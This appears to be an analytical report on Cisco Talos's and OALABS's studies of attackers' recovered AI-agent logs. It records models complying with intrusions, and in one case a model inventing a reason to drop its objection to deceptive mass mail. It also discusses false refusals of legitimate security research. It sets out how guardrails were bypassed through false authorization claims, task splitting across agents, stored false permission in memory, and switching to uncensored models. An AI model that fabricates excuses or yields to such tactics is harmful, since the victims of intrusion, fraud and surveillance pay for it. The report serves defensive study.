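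The same investigation gives strong evidence that the operator of Hephaestus was not doing authorised testing, a question Talos leaves partly open. Talos places Hephaestus among its cases of vulnerability research and penetration testing, and calls it a red team toolkit. Red teams and penetration testers test an organisation's defences with its permission. But this operator sold stolen accounts on a Telegram channel with about 4,500 subscribers, where posts also offered data from South Korean universities and, according to 머니투데이, advertised the operator's own AI hacking service. Oasis Security says it has identified the attacker.

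It is less certain how much of this happened without human involvement. Talos states that the toolkit ran multiple campaigns over several months, with successful compromises mainly in Southeast Asia, and that its operators got it to run unattended. Neither Talos nor the press reports of Oasis Security's work give the number of intrusions, or the share that ran from start to finish without human intervention. There is therefore better evidence that the toolkit could run unattended than that it did so against any particular victim. People must also have done some work before and after the intrusions, since somebody had to pay for the data services and find buyers for the accounts.

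Still, Hephaestus went well beyond a plan. Investigators have found stolen accounts and back doors on victims' servers, as well as the files that describe its agents. The Turkish-speaking miner's team of AI workers, by contrast, apparently never got beyond the prompts.

### Less human attention for each target

Standing instructions save time when an operator attacks many targets, because the operator does most of the thinking once. As an invented example, if breaking into an app by hand takes two hours, and building an agent takes 40 hours plus six minutes per target to read its reports, the agent starts to save time at the 22nd target. After 500 targets, the operator has spent 90 hours instead of 1,000. The Telegram case fits this pattern, since the operator worked out a method by hand and then gave the agent a list.

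The time saved depends on the targets being alike. An agent that follows a fixed method can test hundreds of similar apps, but an unusual network may need new instructions and more of the operator's time. Where the method fits, targets once too small to bother with become worth attacking. A game with 1,300 users might not be worth two hours of a skilled thief's time but could easily be worth six minutes.

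Few figures exist for how much human attention such attacks take. Anthropic estimated that in an espionage operation it disclosed in November 2025, AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. *Hacker Runs Hermes AI Agent Unattended for Post-Exploitation at Thai Finance Ministry* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an intrusion by another group in which the human supplied knowledge of the target and the agent did the repetitive scanning. Both cases suggest that people are still needed mostly to choose and understand the target, which takes less time than the rest but may be harder to automate.

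Standing instructions predate 2026. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an extortionist who kept them in a file that applied to every interaction. Hephaestus went further by giving separate agents their own roles and instructions.

### No single request that shows the purpose

Dividing the work also limits what a model can learn from a single request. One agent might receive a request to list the programs running on a server, another to check whether some logins are valid, and a third to summarise the results in a report. A network administrator could plausibly ask for any of these. Talos argues that guardrails assess each request on its own, so a small, innocuous-looking piece of an intrusion rarely triggers them. The operators of Hephaestus also reportedly worded their instructions neutrally.

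An operation split into stages still has to be coordinated somewhere. In Hephaestus, one instruction file controlled the order of the stages, so an investigator who reads all the files can see the operation's purpose, even though an agent working on one stage may not.

Persistent instructions don't necessarily hide an operator's purpose. The Spanish-speaking operator's files gave the agent an openly criminal character, and the first model objected to the work. The fraud operator did use the agent's memory to hide the purpose, but through a false statement about permission rather than by splitting up the job. A detailed standing brief may give the model more reason to refuse than a request for a single script, because the brief can set out the whole scheme at the start of every session.

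Talos found little or no sign of refusals in Hephaestus, which is consistent with its explanation. But the explanation remains untested because Talos doesn't compare the divided tasks with the same work presented as a single request, and the model might have complied either way. The neutral wording could also have helped. The operators used it together with the division of work, so the two effects can't be separated using these files.

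## Cases in which security research and crime were hard to tell apart

The operator of Hephaestus sold stolen accounts, which leaves little doubt that the toolkit was for crime. Cisco Talos also discusses four other cases of bug hunting and penetration testing with AI, but reports no sale of stolen data or complaint from a victim in any of them. Talos writes that in this kind of work it is hard to tell whether someone was acting for a client or had invented one to get the model's help.

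Permission to test a computer system can come from a published policy instead of a contract. The US government's registry for .gov web addresses considers anyone's research authorized if they make a good-faith effort to follow its *Vulnerability disclosure policy*. Under the *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to confirm that it exists, and may not use it to copy data or gain lasting access. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as computer fraud.

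What testers do is therefore some evidence of whether they had permission. A public policy of this kind may be enough for someone who stops after confirming a flaw, but copying a customer database requires a much more specific agreement.

### A bug hunter with written limits

The operator with the clearest signs of permission worked in a private, invitation-only programme on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bug bounties for companies. The operator's instruction file listed the systems open to testing, the systems that were off limits and the kinds of flaw the programme excluded. It also restricted the agent to tests an outsider could run without logging in. Payouts rose from $100–$150 for minor flaws to $1,200–$1,600 for the most serious.

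The agent followed a strict sequence, from surveying the target to preparing the report. It had to save the evidence for every finding immediately and support each suspected flaw with one more targeted test. The workspace eventually contained more than 40 findings, each with its own evidence and a draft submission to Bugcrowd. At the programme's rates, 40 valid findings would have earned between $4,000 and $64,000, so the operator had an ordinary financial reason to stay within the rules.

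Talos concludes that the user appeared to be a legitimate researcher. A person could invent such a file to deceive a model, but Talos treats the programme as real, and a list of forbidden targets would be an odd thing to include in a pretext. The draft submissions are stronger evidence, because they would be of little use to anyone who didn't mean to send them. Talos says it saw several examples of the same pattern but doesn't give a number.

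The main point against the operator is carelessness. If this workspace reached Talos as the others did, through files exposed by mistake, then anyone who found them could read notes on a company's possibly unfixed flaws. That would be a serious lapse for a security researcher, but hardly a sign of criminal intent. Talos also doesn't say how many of the 40 findings were genuine or how many Bugcrowd accepted.

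### A novice looking for critical bugs

Other bug hunters gave the model much less guidance. Talos describes one who asked for critical bugs in every category at once, urged the model to be creative and complained about disappointing results, but never suggested where to look. This person also repeatedly told the model to minimize its use of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage. Talos thought this was either a novice trying to break into vulnerability research or someone with unethical intentions, but leaned towards a novice hoping to make money from bug bounty reports.

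The thrift and the fixation on critical flaws both fit a beginner who is paying for the AI and hopes to earn the money back, since critical flaws earn the largest bounties. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, complained of a similar habit when he closed its bounty programme. In the announcement, which LWN quotes, he described bug reporters who try too hard to twist whatever they find into a critical vulnerability.

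Other requests are more worrying. The user repeatedly asked for working proof that an outsider could run commands on the target's server, and once asked for a back door. The requests for proof may be innocent, because bounty programmes ask for it. *Raising the bar* (2026), from the code-hosting company GitHub, calls a report incomplete unless it demonstrates what an attacker could achieve. A beginner could easily take this as a reason to go as far as possible.

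A back door is much harder to excuse because it gives lasting access, which CISA's template rules out, and because a stranger might find and use it. Talos doesn't say whether anyone installed this one. Its account also refers sometimes to one actor and sometimes to several, so the person who wanted the back door may not be the one who wrote the bounty reports. The models often asked for proof of authorization in these cases.

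### The burden on bug bounty programmes

Even a harmless novice can take up a good deal of a programme's time. A model can write a plausible report in minutes, but the recipient has to reproduce the flaw or show that it doesn't exist. Talos found unskilled users who had the model write their reports, in some cases straight into their e-mail drafts. It expects such reports to have little value and their senders to be unable to answer questions about them. *Bug bounty*, a notice from the small software company MakePlans, describes reporters in almost the same way. The company ended its programme because many of them did not understand their own findings and ignored its follow-up messages.

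On 10 March 2026, Bugcrowd announced that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, not counting legitimate reports produced in traditional ways. It attributed the growth partly to novices using AI agents and partly to automated bulk submission. It also traced some of the offending accounts to security firms, which apparently submitted thin reports from many accounts and used Bugcrowd's verdicts to train their own AI systems. Novices like the one in Talos's logs were therefore only one source of the problem.

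Bugcrowd began banning accounts for mass submission and reviewing any account with ten invalid reports in a row, which could lead to a 30-day suspension. It later added identity checks and limited how many open reports an account with a poor record can have.

HackerOne, another large platform, had a similar surge from February. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, reports that the third quarter was its busiest on record, with 130% more reports than a year earlier. In October HackerOne was processing about 2.4 times as many reports as a year before, so it seems to have roughly kept pace. AI agents now handle close to half of the reports, mainly by closing duplicates, spam and other clear-cut cases. Lee, a HackerOne executive, writes that the proportion of useful reports is improving but gives no figure.

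Some programmes have cut back on what they accept or pay for. Google stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme on 1 October 2026, and the pause will last until at least the first quarter of 2027. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", in a statement printed in ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* (2026). GitHub now rewards minor findings with merchandise instead of cash, and in July it split its bounty into a public and a private scheme, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026). Intel has also suspended its payments, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw* (2026) found no stated reason, so the suspension isn't good evidence of a problem with AI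 reports.

The problem changed quickly at curl. Stenberg first required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it, according to LWN. Banning reporters achieved little, because they could open new accounts the next day. The project closed its bounty on 1 February 2026. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the junk was no longer a problem, although reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and almost all of them involved AI. Between 15 and 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, but the maintainers still had to check six or seven reports for each vulnerability they confirmed.

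Ending the rewards may have driven away people who only wanted money. But Lee says more advanced AI models were released the same month, so curl's experience can't show which change mattered more.

The reports had improved, but handling them still exhausted the maintainers. They accepted none in July, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, describes their relief at having time for other work. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 8 August 2026 counts seven reports in the first week after reopening, not the surge they had feared, and one was a confirmed vulnerability of low severity. In the 14 August issue, he reported banning a researcher who seemed to have been grossly misled by his AI.

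Talos's warning about low-value reports therefore matches Google's programme in October well, but curl's programme after the spring rather poorly. This also means that a report written by AI is weak evidence about its sender, who may be a clueless beginner or a capable researcher.

### A tester who went outside the target

The Portuguese-speaking operator's 64 sessions contain signs of real consulting work as well as attacks that are hard to justify. Besides the shopping and health-care sites, the operator worked on a test version of an online business application and other web services. The operator called the work a penetration test, kept spreadsheets of the tests and gave the model a security report in Portuguese with a security company's name on it. Some of the testing took place in a pre-release test environment, where a client would often prefer a consultant to work.

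Talos rates the operator as a junior-to-intermediate security practitioner with less experience as a developer. The operator knew the standard tools and the common types of web flaw, but had to ask how to run the model's code and what cookies were. The model did most of the technical work, issuing more than 500 shell commands, choosing and running the scanning tools, interpreting the results and drafting a vulnerability report. This description could fit a junior consultant who relies heavily on AI.

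It is unclear whether an attack on a website's login was security research or crime. The model had already demonstrated that the site would accept login attempts in batches. The operator then asked it to find real credentials, and the model turned the demonstration into a reusable password-guessing tool, ran it in the background and monitored its progress. When the tool found none, the operator asked for larger batches and another username. The surviving log records about 1.9 million guesses and no successful login.

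Under CISA's template, the demonstration would have been enough. But a contract for a penetration test can allow more, since some clients want to know whether an attacker would get in. The 1.9 million guesses could therefore be a service that the site's owner paid for or an attempted break-in, depending on whether there was such a contract.

The operator's later work on a shared-hosting server, where a company runs many customers' websites on the same machine, is harder to defend as security research. The operator acknowledged that the server's address did not belong to the target, yet later tested passwords there against file transfer, database and remote login services. A client can't give permission to attack someone else's server. The hosting company could have agreed separately, but Talos mentions no sign that it did.

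Other evidence could support either reading. In some conversations the operator claimed to own the site or server under attack. If these were clients' systems, the claim was false, but a real consultant might still make it to avoid a long explanation. The operator also asked the model for a fake personnel form to collect passwords, and the model declined. Consultants use forms like this in authorized tests of a company's staff, and criminals use them to steal passwords.

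The most likely explanation is probably that a junior consultant had some real clients and did more than those clients had agreed to. But the security report could have come from somewhere else, and Talos doesn't say it checked with the company named on it or the site owners.

### Surveillance cameras and a supposed competition

A Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly told the model that the work was part of a capture-the-flag competition. In these contests, players usually search for pieces of text, called flags, hidden in systems that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable. According to Talos, however, the targets seemed to be live commercial services. The operator wanted to use a gateway that resells access to AI models, despite not having enough credit. The operator also wanted to watch video on streaming services, including platforms for live surveillance cameras, without an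 account or subscription.

Some details fit a competition. The operator ruled out password guessing and tricking people, as contest rules often do, and the model drafted reports on what it found. The operator also told the model to stay behind a proxy, which hides where traffic comes from, but that is weak evidence of guilt because security researchers use proxies too.

The model found that outsiders could reach stored recordings directly, and its saved output lists several valid recordings, some about 23 and a half hours long. It then built the operator a video player and scripts to record the streams. A single short clip would have proved the flaw, while tools for repeated viewing and recording are useful mainly to somebody who wants the footage. The people on camera had presumably not agreed to any of this.

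Near the end, the operator tried to take control of a server. The model adapted published attack code for a supposedly new flaw in common web server software and ran it repeatedly against a public service. The service reacted as if it were crashing, but the model never gained control and recorded the attempt as a failure. A competition might well include such an attack on a machine set up for it, but repeatedly crashing a live service could interrupt other people's use even if the break-in failed.

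It is very hard to imagine that anyone permitted all this. The operator's purpose is less clear, because Talos doesn't report that anyone sold the recordings, published them or used them for blackmail. The operator may have wanted free video and free AI, enjoyed the challenge, or planned something worse.

The operator wrote relatively little in these sessions that could show whether the work was research or crime, usually supplying only a goal, some credentials or an occasional hint. The model took at least 4,200 actions, about 2,100 per session, compared with roughly eight shell commands per session for the Portuguese-speaking tester. As agents do more of the work on their own, investigators will have longer logs but may have fewer of the user's own words from which to judge intent.

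### Judging permission from the files

In all four cases, the users wanted to find weaknesses and prove they were real, and most also wanted to write them up. A stretch of log from any of them could plausibly come from a consultant, a beginner or a criminal. An orderly process doesn't reliably distinguish research from crime either, because the Bugcrowd researcher's step-by-step instructions have a good deal in common with the criminal playbooks of Hephaestus.

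A user's statements to the model are the weakest evidence of whether the work was legitimate research, since anyone can type them. Working documents such as test spreadsheets and draft submissions are better evidence, because they take effort to produce and are mostly useful to someone who really has a client or a programme to report to. The best evidence in these files is what the user did on reaching a limit. The Bugcrowd researcher wrote the limits into the agent's instructions, while the Portuguese-speaking tester acknowledged one and later crossed it.

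Even so, an investigator can more easily use logs to show that permission was missing than that it existed. An attack on a server that the client doesn't own falls outside any agreement with that client, but a session that stays within a list of approved targets proves only that the user had such a list. To confirm the agreement, the investigator would have to ask Bugcrowd, the security company or the owner of the website. Talos doesn't report doing so in any of the four cases, although it may have had good reasons not to, such as protecting an investigation.

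Talos could not always tell security research from crime, even after reading whole collections of files after the event. A model has to distinguish the two during the conversation, often before the user has done anything that reveals their intent.

It would help to classify each piece of work rather than the person who did it. The Portuguese-speaking tester may have been authorized to probe the pre-release application but not to try passwords on the hosting company's server. Labeling this person a consultant or a criminal would either excuse the password attempts or condemn work that a client may have ordered.

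### Whether "threat actor" fits the sample

Talos says in its introduction that each of its three categories shows how threat actors are using AI. But one category covers bug bounties and vulnerability research, and there Talos found an apparently legitimate researcher and several others like them. Infosecurity Magazine goes further, writing of "criminals" without mentioning the researcher. Axios likewise calls the people in the sample hackers and cybercriminals.

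Five of the eleven cases belong to this category, if the Bugcrowd researcher and the novice count separately. The label "threat actor" clearly fits the operator of Hephaestus, and the Chinese-speaking operator's conduct justifies it too. The attack on the hosting server justifies it for the Portuguese-speaking tester, but the rest of that tester's work may not. The label is unproven for the novice and wrong for the Bugcrowd researcher, if Talos's own judgement of the researcher is right. Talos picked its cases for variety, so they don't show what share of the whole corpus came from legitimate users. That share could be smaller than in these cases, or considerably larger, since the post describes "a lot of actors" doing bug bounty or vulnerability research.

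The label also affects Talos's finding about skill. One of its examples of what sophisticated actors achieve is a pipeline for finding zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Talos adds that these actors may disclose the flaws or sell them, depending on their intentions. Disclosing a flaw to the maker helps get it fixed, so some of the evidence that AI strengthens skilled attackers may come from people who attack nobody without permission. That evidence is still relevant to what attackers could do, because a criminal could run the same pipeline, but it doesn't show how many criminals have one.

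## When the models refused and when they complied

Cisco Talos's main finding about AI companies is that their guardrails "did not provide much protection". Talos supports this by saying that most actors got a model to comply without sophisticated tricks, and that guardrails "accomplished little" when they did engage. The cases support the first claim well, but the second is only partly right, because the models objected in several cases and some of the objections held.

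The attackers got help by claiming ownership or permission that the model could not check, labeling the work as harmless, splitting it into small pieces, and storing instructions that applied to every session.

### Objections in the eleven cases

"None reported" in the table means that Talos mentions no objection, not that the model never made one.

| Case | Objection recorded? | When it came | What followed | Does the evidence allow a judgement? |
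|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android TV flooding tools | Yes, increasingly firm | After the model had built the basic tools | The model kept objecting and the operator kept asking | Yes, though some files are missing |
| Bulk mail | Yes | When the operator raised the question of legality | The model withdrew the objection after one unverified claim | Yes |
| React2Shell harvester | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No, Talos recovered no conversation |
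| Mining on torrent clients | None reported | Not applicable | The model did general server work | No, the conversations don't concern the mining |
| Fraud chatbot | None reported | Not applicable | The operator got a working system | Partly, since Talos describes the instructions but not the replies |
| Telegram Mini Apps | Yes | When the operator first looked for flaws in an app | The operator switched to an uncensored model | Yes |
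| Hephaestus | Little or none | Not applicable | The agents broke into real systems | Partly, since there is no count of requests |
| Bugcrowd researcher | None | Not applicable | The model helped with apparently permitted work | Yes, but there was probably nothing to refuse |
| Novice bug hunter | Yes, often | Before testing, and again as the requests went further | Some limits held and others gave way | Partly, since the account may mix several people |
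| Portuguese-speaking tester | Yes, in some conversations | At particular requests | The model declined some tasks and carried out comparable ones | Yes, for single tasks |
| Chinese-speaking operator | None reported | Not applicable | The model collected recordings and attacked a live server | Partly, since Talos prints little of two very long sessions |

The models objected at least once in five of the eleven cases. The React2Shell and mining cases can't count for or against guardrails without a relevant conversation, and the model was apparently right to help the Bugcrowd researcher. That leaves eight cases in which a refusal would have been appropriate at some point, including the five with objections. All eight operators still got a good deal of help. (Talos chose its cases for variety, so five in eight is not an estimate of how often models object.)

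### Android TVs: firm refusals, too late

The model asked about the target before writing flooding tools for a supposed home network test, but the operator mentioned Android TVs only after the model had written them. The model began to object while the operator was asking for further changes, probably because the number of connected devices was growing, Cisco Talos thinks.

From then on, the operator repeatedly tried to persuade the model. The operator claimed that the devices were their own virtual machines (simulated computers running on a real one) and that the suspicious network addresses were there to make the traffic realistic. The model kept objecting. Part of this long argument is unclear because Talos could not recover several text files that the operator and the model were discussing.

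The operator made much the same kind of claim as at the start, but the conversation now contained evidence against it. The refusals were therefore well founded, but came too late to affect the code the operator already had. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a similar delay in another attacker's logs. Most of the blocks came when that attacker asked how to profit from data already stolen, and the attacker eventually got suggestions anyway.

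Talos uses the Android TV case as an example of guardrails achieving little. That is fair for the basic tools, since televisions were already connecting to them. But Talos undervalues the later refusals, because this operator needed the model for every repair. Talos reports no attack with the tools, but its account doesn't show whether the refusals were the reason.

### Bulk mail: a correct objection, then a reversal

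In the bulk-mail case, the operator asked about legality, and the model's first answer was good. It distinguished between a company cleaning up its own list of people who had agreed to receive mail and one writing to lists from elsewhere. It pointed out that shoppers on one of the lists had never signed up to the social website named in the message, and that a subject line about an account update implied a relationship that might not exist. It called the plan "phishing-adjacent".

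The operator disputed this on legal grounds. The model conceded the general point but kept its main objection, that the CAN-SPAM Act, the US law on commercial e-mail, still prohibits deceptive headers. The operator then claimed that the old website once had about 50 million users. With no further evidence, the model concluded that the recipients were the site's users after all, that the subject lines were accurate, and that "the ethical question evaporates".

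The model also made up a reason to believe the claim. The lists' names referred to other companies and products, and the model suggested that an internal team had simply used those names to label batches of exported data. The operator had never said this and, according to Cisco Talos, had elsewhere described the lists as separate audiences from third parties.

This is a worse failure than believing a tester who claims to have a client. A model usually can't check whether a contract exists, but here the names of the lists and the operator's own descriptions contradicted the claim, and the model had just been discussing those names. Even if the claim had been true, a person could be in the old site's records without ever having joined, because the site had enrolled the contacts in its members' address books.

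The reversal fits a pattern in Cisco's own tests. *AIは何度も話しかけると“落ちる” ガードレール突破検証で分かった最も安全なLLM* (田渕, 2026) reports that models resist most single attempts to get a harmful answer but do less well over long conversations. The bulk-mail model resisted one challenge but complied after the next. In the Android TV case, however, the model became firmer as the conversation went on, so length alone doesn't decide the result. What the user reveals probably matters too, since the Android TV operator kept supplying evidence of a botnet, while the mail operator gave an excuse.

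### Telegram: a refusal that moved the work

The Spanish-speaking operator spent a lot of time trying to persuade the first model to look for flaws in a Telegram app. The model refused, so the operator switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly and without objection. Cisco Talos doesn't name either model or say how long the operator argued with the first.

The switch was not new. Cisco Talos' *cybercriminal abuse of large language models* had already reported that some criminals were using uncensored models or models built for crime. Alternatives are also easy to find. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined 8,608 repositories of open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) whose safety training had been altered. The number of distinct models is probably much smaller, because several repositories can hold versions of the same one, but an attacker needs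 only one that is good enough.

The replacement was good enough for the Telegram operator. Some of the apps had elementary flaws, such as a test mode the developers had left in, and finding those may not have required an especially capable model. A refusal would hinder an attacker more if the target were well defended and only the most capable models, which have guardrails, could break in.

Changing models can also hide an attacker from the AI company. 田渕 notes that a model running on the user's own hardware sends no prompts to a cloud service. The Hacker News reports that in the intrusion at Thailand's finance ministry, the agent ran on the operator's machine and no company had an account it could close. The operator had turned off the requirement that a person approve risky commands. The one remaining safeguard stopped the agent from wiping the operator's machine but did not protect the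 ministry's systems.

Talos doesn't say whether the Telegram operator's uncensored model ran locally. If it did, the first model's refusal may also have ended its developer's chance of noticing the later attacks.

### Uneven limits on security testing

The novice bug hunter met the most resistance in the eleven cases. When the user asked the model to test one company's systems, it replied that doing so without permission would break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It requested a link to a bug bounty programme or a written statement of what the user was allowed to test.

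A link to a public programme can be useful evidence of permission, because the programme gives permission to anyone who follows its rules. The model only has to check whether the request falls within the published limits, not who the user is. A private contract is harder to verify, because a user could forge one or paste in somebody else's.

In another exchange, the model agreed to confirm certain flaws by reading data but refused to change, create or delete anything on the live system, whether or not the work was for a bounty. This limit is close to the one in CISA's template, and it has the advantage that a user could not get around it by falsely claiming to work for a bounty programme.

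The model dropped other objections when the user pushed back. For example, it objected to writing proof that an outsider could run commands on a server, until the user insisted on having something to demonstrate the impact. At times, according to Cisco Talos, the user only had to repeat that the work was for a bug bounty. Talos adds that "this even extended" to a request for a back door, but doesn't make clear whether the model agreed.

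The model was also inconsistent with the Portuguese-speaking tester. It refused to run somebody else's attack code against a live website and asked for written authorization. It also recognized that the personnel form was fake and declined to make it. In other conversations, it accepted a short claim of ownership and went on to probe sites, get past their protective filters and attack their logins. The 1.9 million password guesses come from this tester's sessions.

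No obvious principle would forbid the form and allow the guesses. Perhaps the form and the attack code were immediately recognisable as dangerous, while the password-guessing tool grew out of a harmless demonstration through a series of small changes. The tester may also have used different models in different sessions, and a model's answers depend partly on chance. Talos doesn't publish enough to choose between these explanations.

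The Chinese-speaking operator's case makes the inconsistency look worse. The operator had described the work as a competition, and the model repeatedly tried to attack a live service through a memory fault in the web server software NGINX. The Portuguese-speaking tester asked for an attack that also relied on an NGINX memory fault, possibly the same one, but that model would not start without written permission. Without knowing which models were involved, a reader can't tell whether one company's guardrails were better or whether the competition story made the difference.

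### Where no objection appears

Hephaestus is the strongest support for Talos's finding, because the intrusions had real victims and Talos found almost no sign that a model had refused. According to 머니투데이, Hephaestus was built on Claude Code, so Anthropic's guardrails were probably in place but apparently did very little. Talos notes that uncensored models run locally have no guardrails, but that probably doesn't explain the lack of refusals here.

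The fraud operator's case is weaker evidence because Talos describes the false permission stored in the model's memory and the system that resulted, but not how the model replied to individual requests. The operator clearly got a lot of help, but it is less certain that the stored permission was the reason, since the model might have done some of the work, such as setting up a chatbot, without it.

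The Bugcrowd researcher's work also drew no objections, but it was probably permitted, so stopping it would have been a false refusal, meaning the refusal of a legitimate request.

### What the refusals achieved

A refusal can prevent a harm, delay it, move the work to another model, or have no effect. Talos's phrase "accomplished little" covers the last three outcomes, though the differences between them matter a great deal to a potential victim.

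The logs contain some evidence that refusals stopped attackers, but only from completing single tasks. The model did not make the Portuguese-speaking tester's fake password form or run the attack code against that live website, and it refused to alter live systems for the novice. Talos doesn't report that either user got these things done another way. Still, each log covers only the tool that kept it, and somebody who knows a little web design could make a fake form by hand. Talos doesn't report that a refusal made an operator abandon a whole project in any of the eleven cases.

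Delay is easier to establish, since the Android TV operator had to argue with the model for further work and the Telegram operator lost time on the first model. Talos doesn't say how long either delay lasted. A short delay could matter to someone with hijacked televisions, because rival botnets compete for the same devices, but it would matter much less to someone whose targets will still have the same flaws next month.

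The Telegram case is the only one in which Talos reports an operator moving the work to another model because of a refusal. The clearest example of an objection with no effect is the bulk-mail case, in which the model withdrew its objection and accepted the mailing. In some of the novice's exchanges, repeating a claim was also enough to get past the model's objection.

One operator can also get several of these results. In the Android TV case, the model's initial questions had no visible effect, but its later refusals caused at least some delay. Talos classes the whole case as a failure, which hides that the guardrails worked better once the model had more information.

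Talos is therefore right that guardrails offered weak protection against the people in its sample. But refusals sometimes stopped a particular step, and they made at least two operators work harder, so the cases don't show that refusals are useless.

### The attackers who gave up

Talos was also least likely to find attacks that a refusal had prevented, because someone who gives up after a refusal rarely leaves an exposed server behind. Its cases can't distinguish a model that stopped nine out of ten novices from one that stopped none, since both could leave similar-looking exposed servers, though the second would leave more.

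The logs can also make refusals look more effective than they were. Talos could see the Telegram operator change models because it had files from both stages. If the operator had moved to a different computer, the first machine's logs would have ended with the refusal, as if the guardrails had stopped the work. The tasks that the model declined for the Portuguese-speaking tester may likewise have continued where Talos couldn't see them.

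### The cost of refusing more often

Biasini's verdict is milder than the post's. He told Axios that he had hoped for "a little bit more protection", but that models are in a difficult position because they "have to actually support people that do vulnerability research for a living". They also have to support red teams. Refusing every request to attack a login would have stopped the Portuguese-speaking tester's 1.9 million guesses, but it would also have stopped a consultant from running the same test at a client's request.

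Talos has also complained about that kind of refusal. In *Sorry, I can't help with that*, a Talos newsletter published about three weeks after the log study, Bianco (2026) argues that defenders will lose their advantage over attackers unless they can customise guardrails. The two positions are compatible, since a model can comply with a criminal who gives a false story in one conversation and refuse a legitimate defender in another. Attackers' logs can't show how often guardrails block legitimate work, so a model that refused every request would do perfectly on them despite being useless to the Bugcrowd researcher.

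This defence applies best to the early requests in the Android TV case, which could have come from someone with a real network to test, and to much of the bug hunting. It applies much less well to the Chinese-speaking operator's repeated attacks on a live service, and hardly at all to the bulk mail. In that case, the model had already explained what was wrong with the misleading subject line it later accepted, and keeping to its first answer would not have hindered legitimate security testers.

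## What other investigators found in recovered logs

Cisco Talos looked at many operators but published few counts. Other security teams have studied one attacker or a handful much more closely, and one team counted how often the models blocked a request.

### One attacker's thousand sessions

The most detailed of these investigations is OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, which the malware research group published in June 2026. A friend of the group found that someone had broken into their server and was using it to attack others. Before cleaning the machine, the friend downloaded the intruder's working directory and gave it to OALABS. The directory contained complete installations of Claude Code and Codex, with more than 1,000 sessions. These included the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' written reasoning and any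 policy violations the agents had logged. OALABS had Claude write a program to sort the material because there was so much of it.

The files also documented breaches of at least 14 companies. The attacker used Claude for most of the work. According to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, the attacker would paste in a list of addresses with a vague instruction to investigate them. Claude then found the services exposed to the internet, looked up their known flaws, wrote attack code and copied out data. It also wrote a report on each victim in the style of a penetration tester and estimated what the stolen files were worth. Codex had a smaller role. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* mentions its use for researching the market for stolen access, reviewing reports and checking suspicious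 programs running on the attacker's own servers.

The breaches are better documented than most of the results in Talos's cases, because OALABS had the conversations, the tools and the records of the intrusions from one machine. There is no comparable evidence that the attacker made money. The dollar figures in the reports were a model's guesses, and Help Net Security writes that nothing in the logs confirms a sale or a theft of funds. The attacker came closest with a machine that routed bitcoin payments and had a wallet holding about 69.71 bitcoin, worth roughly $4 million. But the file with the wallet's keys was encrypted, and the coins stayed out of reach. (A sale arranged in a private chat wouldn't necessarily appear in a coding agent's logs, so the attacker may have earned something that OALABS couldn't see.)

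OALABS considered the attacker unskilled, partly because the prompts were vague and full of typing errors. OALABS also thought another AI agent might have written some of the prompts, according to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*.

### What the ten blocks show

Across the 1,000 or more sessions, Claude logged nine policy violations and Codex logged one. That is at most one block for every 100 sessions, and Talos published no comparable figure. This is not a refusal rate, because a single session can contain many requests and some sessions were harmless, such as one in which the attacker asked Claude to edit a CV. The copied installation also included old sessions from its rightful owner. OALABS calls all 1,000 "attacker sessions", but it is unclear how carefully it separated the two users for this count.

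The count also seems to leave out requests that a model declined in its reply. VPNCentral reports that Codex refused several requests, including ones to scan live targets without authorization, navigate the dark web (sites that ordinary browsers can't reach, some of them criminal markets) and display a secret key. Only one violation appears in Codex's logs, so the count of ten blocks probably understates how often the two models refused requests.

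Still, the AI tools blocked little of the work, considering that the attacker broke into 14 companies. The attacker presented all of it as an authorized red team exercise. After a block, the attacker toned down the request and emphasized the claimed authorization more, which usually worked.

Most of the blocks came after the break-ins, when the attacker asked for ways to profit from the stolen data. Help Net Security notes that the models often correctly identified this as something a real red team would be unlikely to need, but the attacker eventually got options that included extortion and selling the data.

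According to BGR, Claude refused to help steal data from the digital accounts of an individual and their family, despite the attacker's claims about a red team, because authorized exercises don't target specific people. BGR calls this the only safeguard the attacker failed to get past, presumably not counting Codex's refusals.

Unlike the others, this limit didn't depend on whether the attacker really had a client, because a company can't authorize anyone to break into the accounts of somebody's relatives. The novice bug hunter in Talos's logs met a similar limit when a model refused to alter a live system, regardless of any bounty. Two examples are not many, but they suggest that a model is more likely to keep refusing when the request would be wrong even if the user's story were true.

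OALABS doesn't want the models to refuse more. One of its researchers points out in an editor's note that false refusals already interfere with legitimate security work. The group itself ran into several policy blocks while building its log-sorting program. He adds that attackers could probably do the same things with less restrictive models, such as the Chinese model Kimi, and that even people may be unable to tell a red team's work from a real intrusion.

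These are good arguments against blocking more scanning or exploit code, but they are much weaker against blocking the requests about money. A red team might estimate what a breach would cost its client, but it has little reason to rank a list of companies by how much ransom each might pay. Refusing the requests about money more firmly would hinder defenders very little, though it would also do less good than an earlier refusal, since the attacker would already have the data.

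The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both of which OALABS describes as at least one generation behind the best models at the time, so the case can't show how newer guardrails would have performed. BGR mentions that Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 routes risky requests to an Opus model. That limits the capability available to an attacker, but this attacker carried out 14 breaches with an Opus model.

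### Gambit Security's three operators

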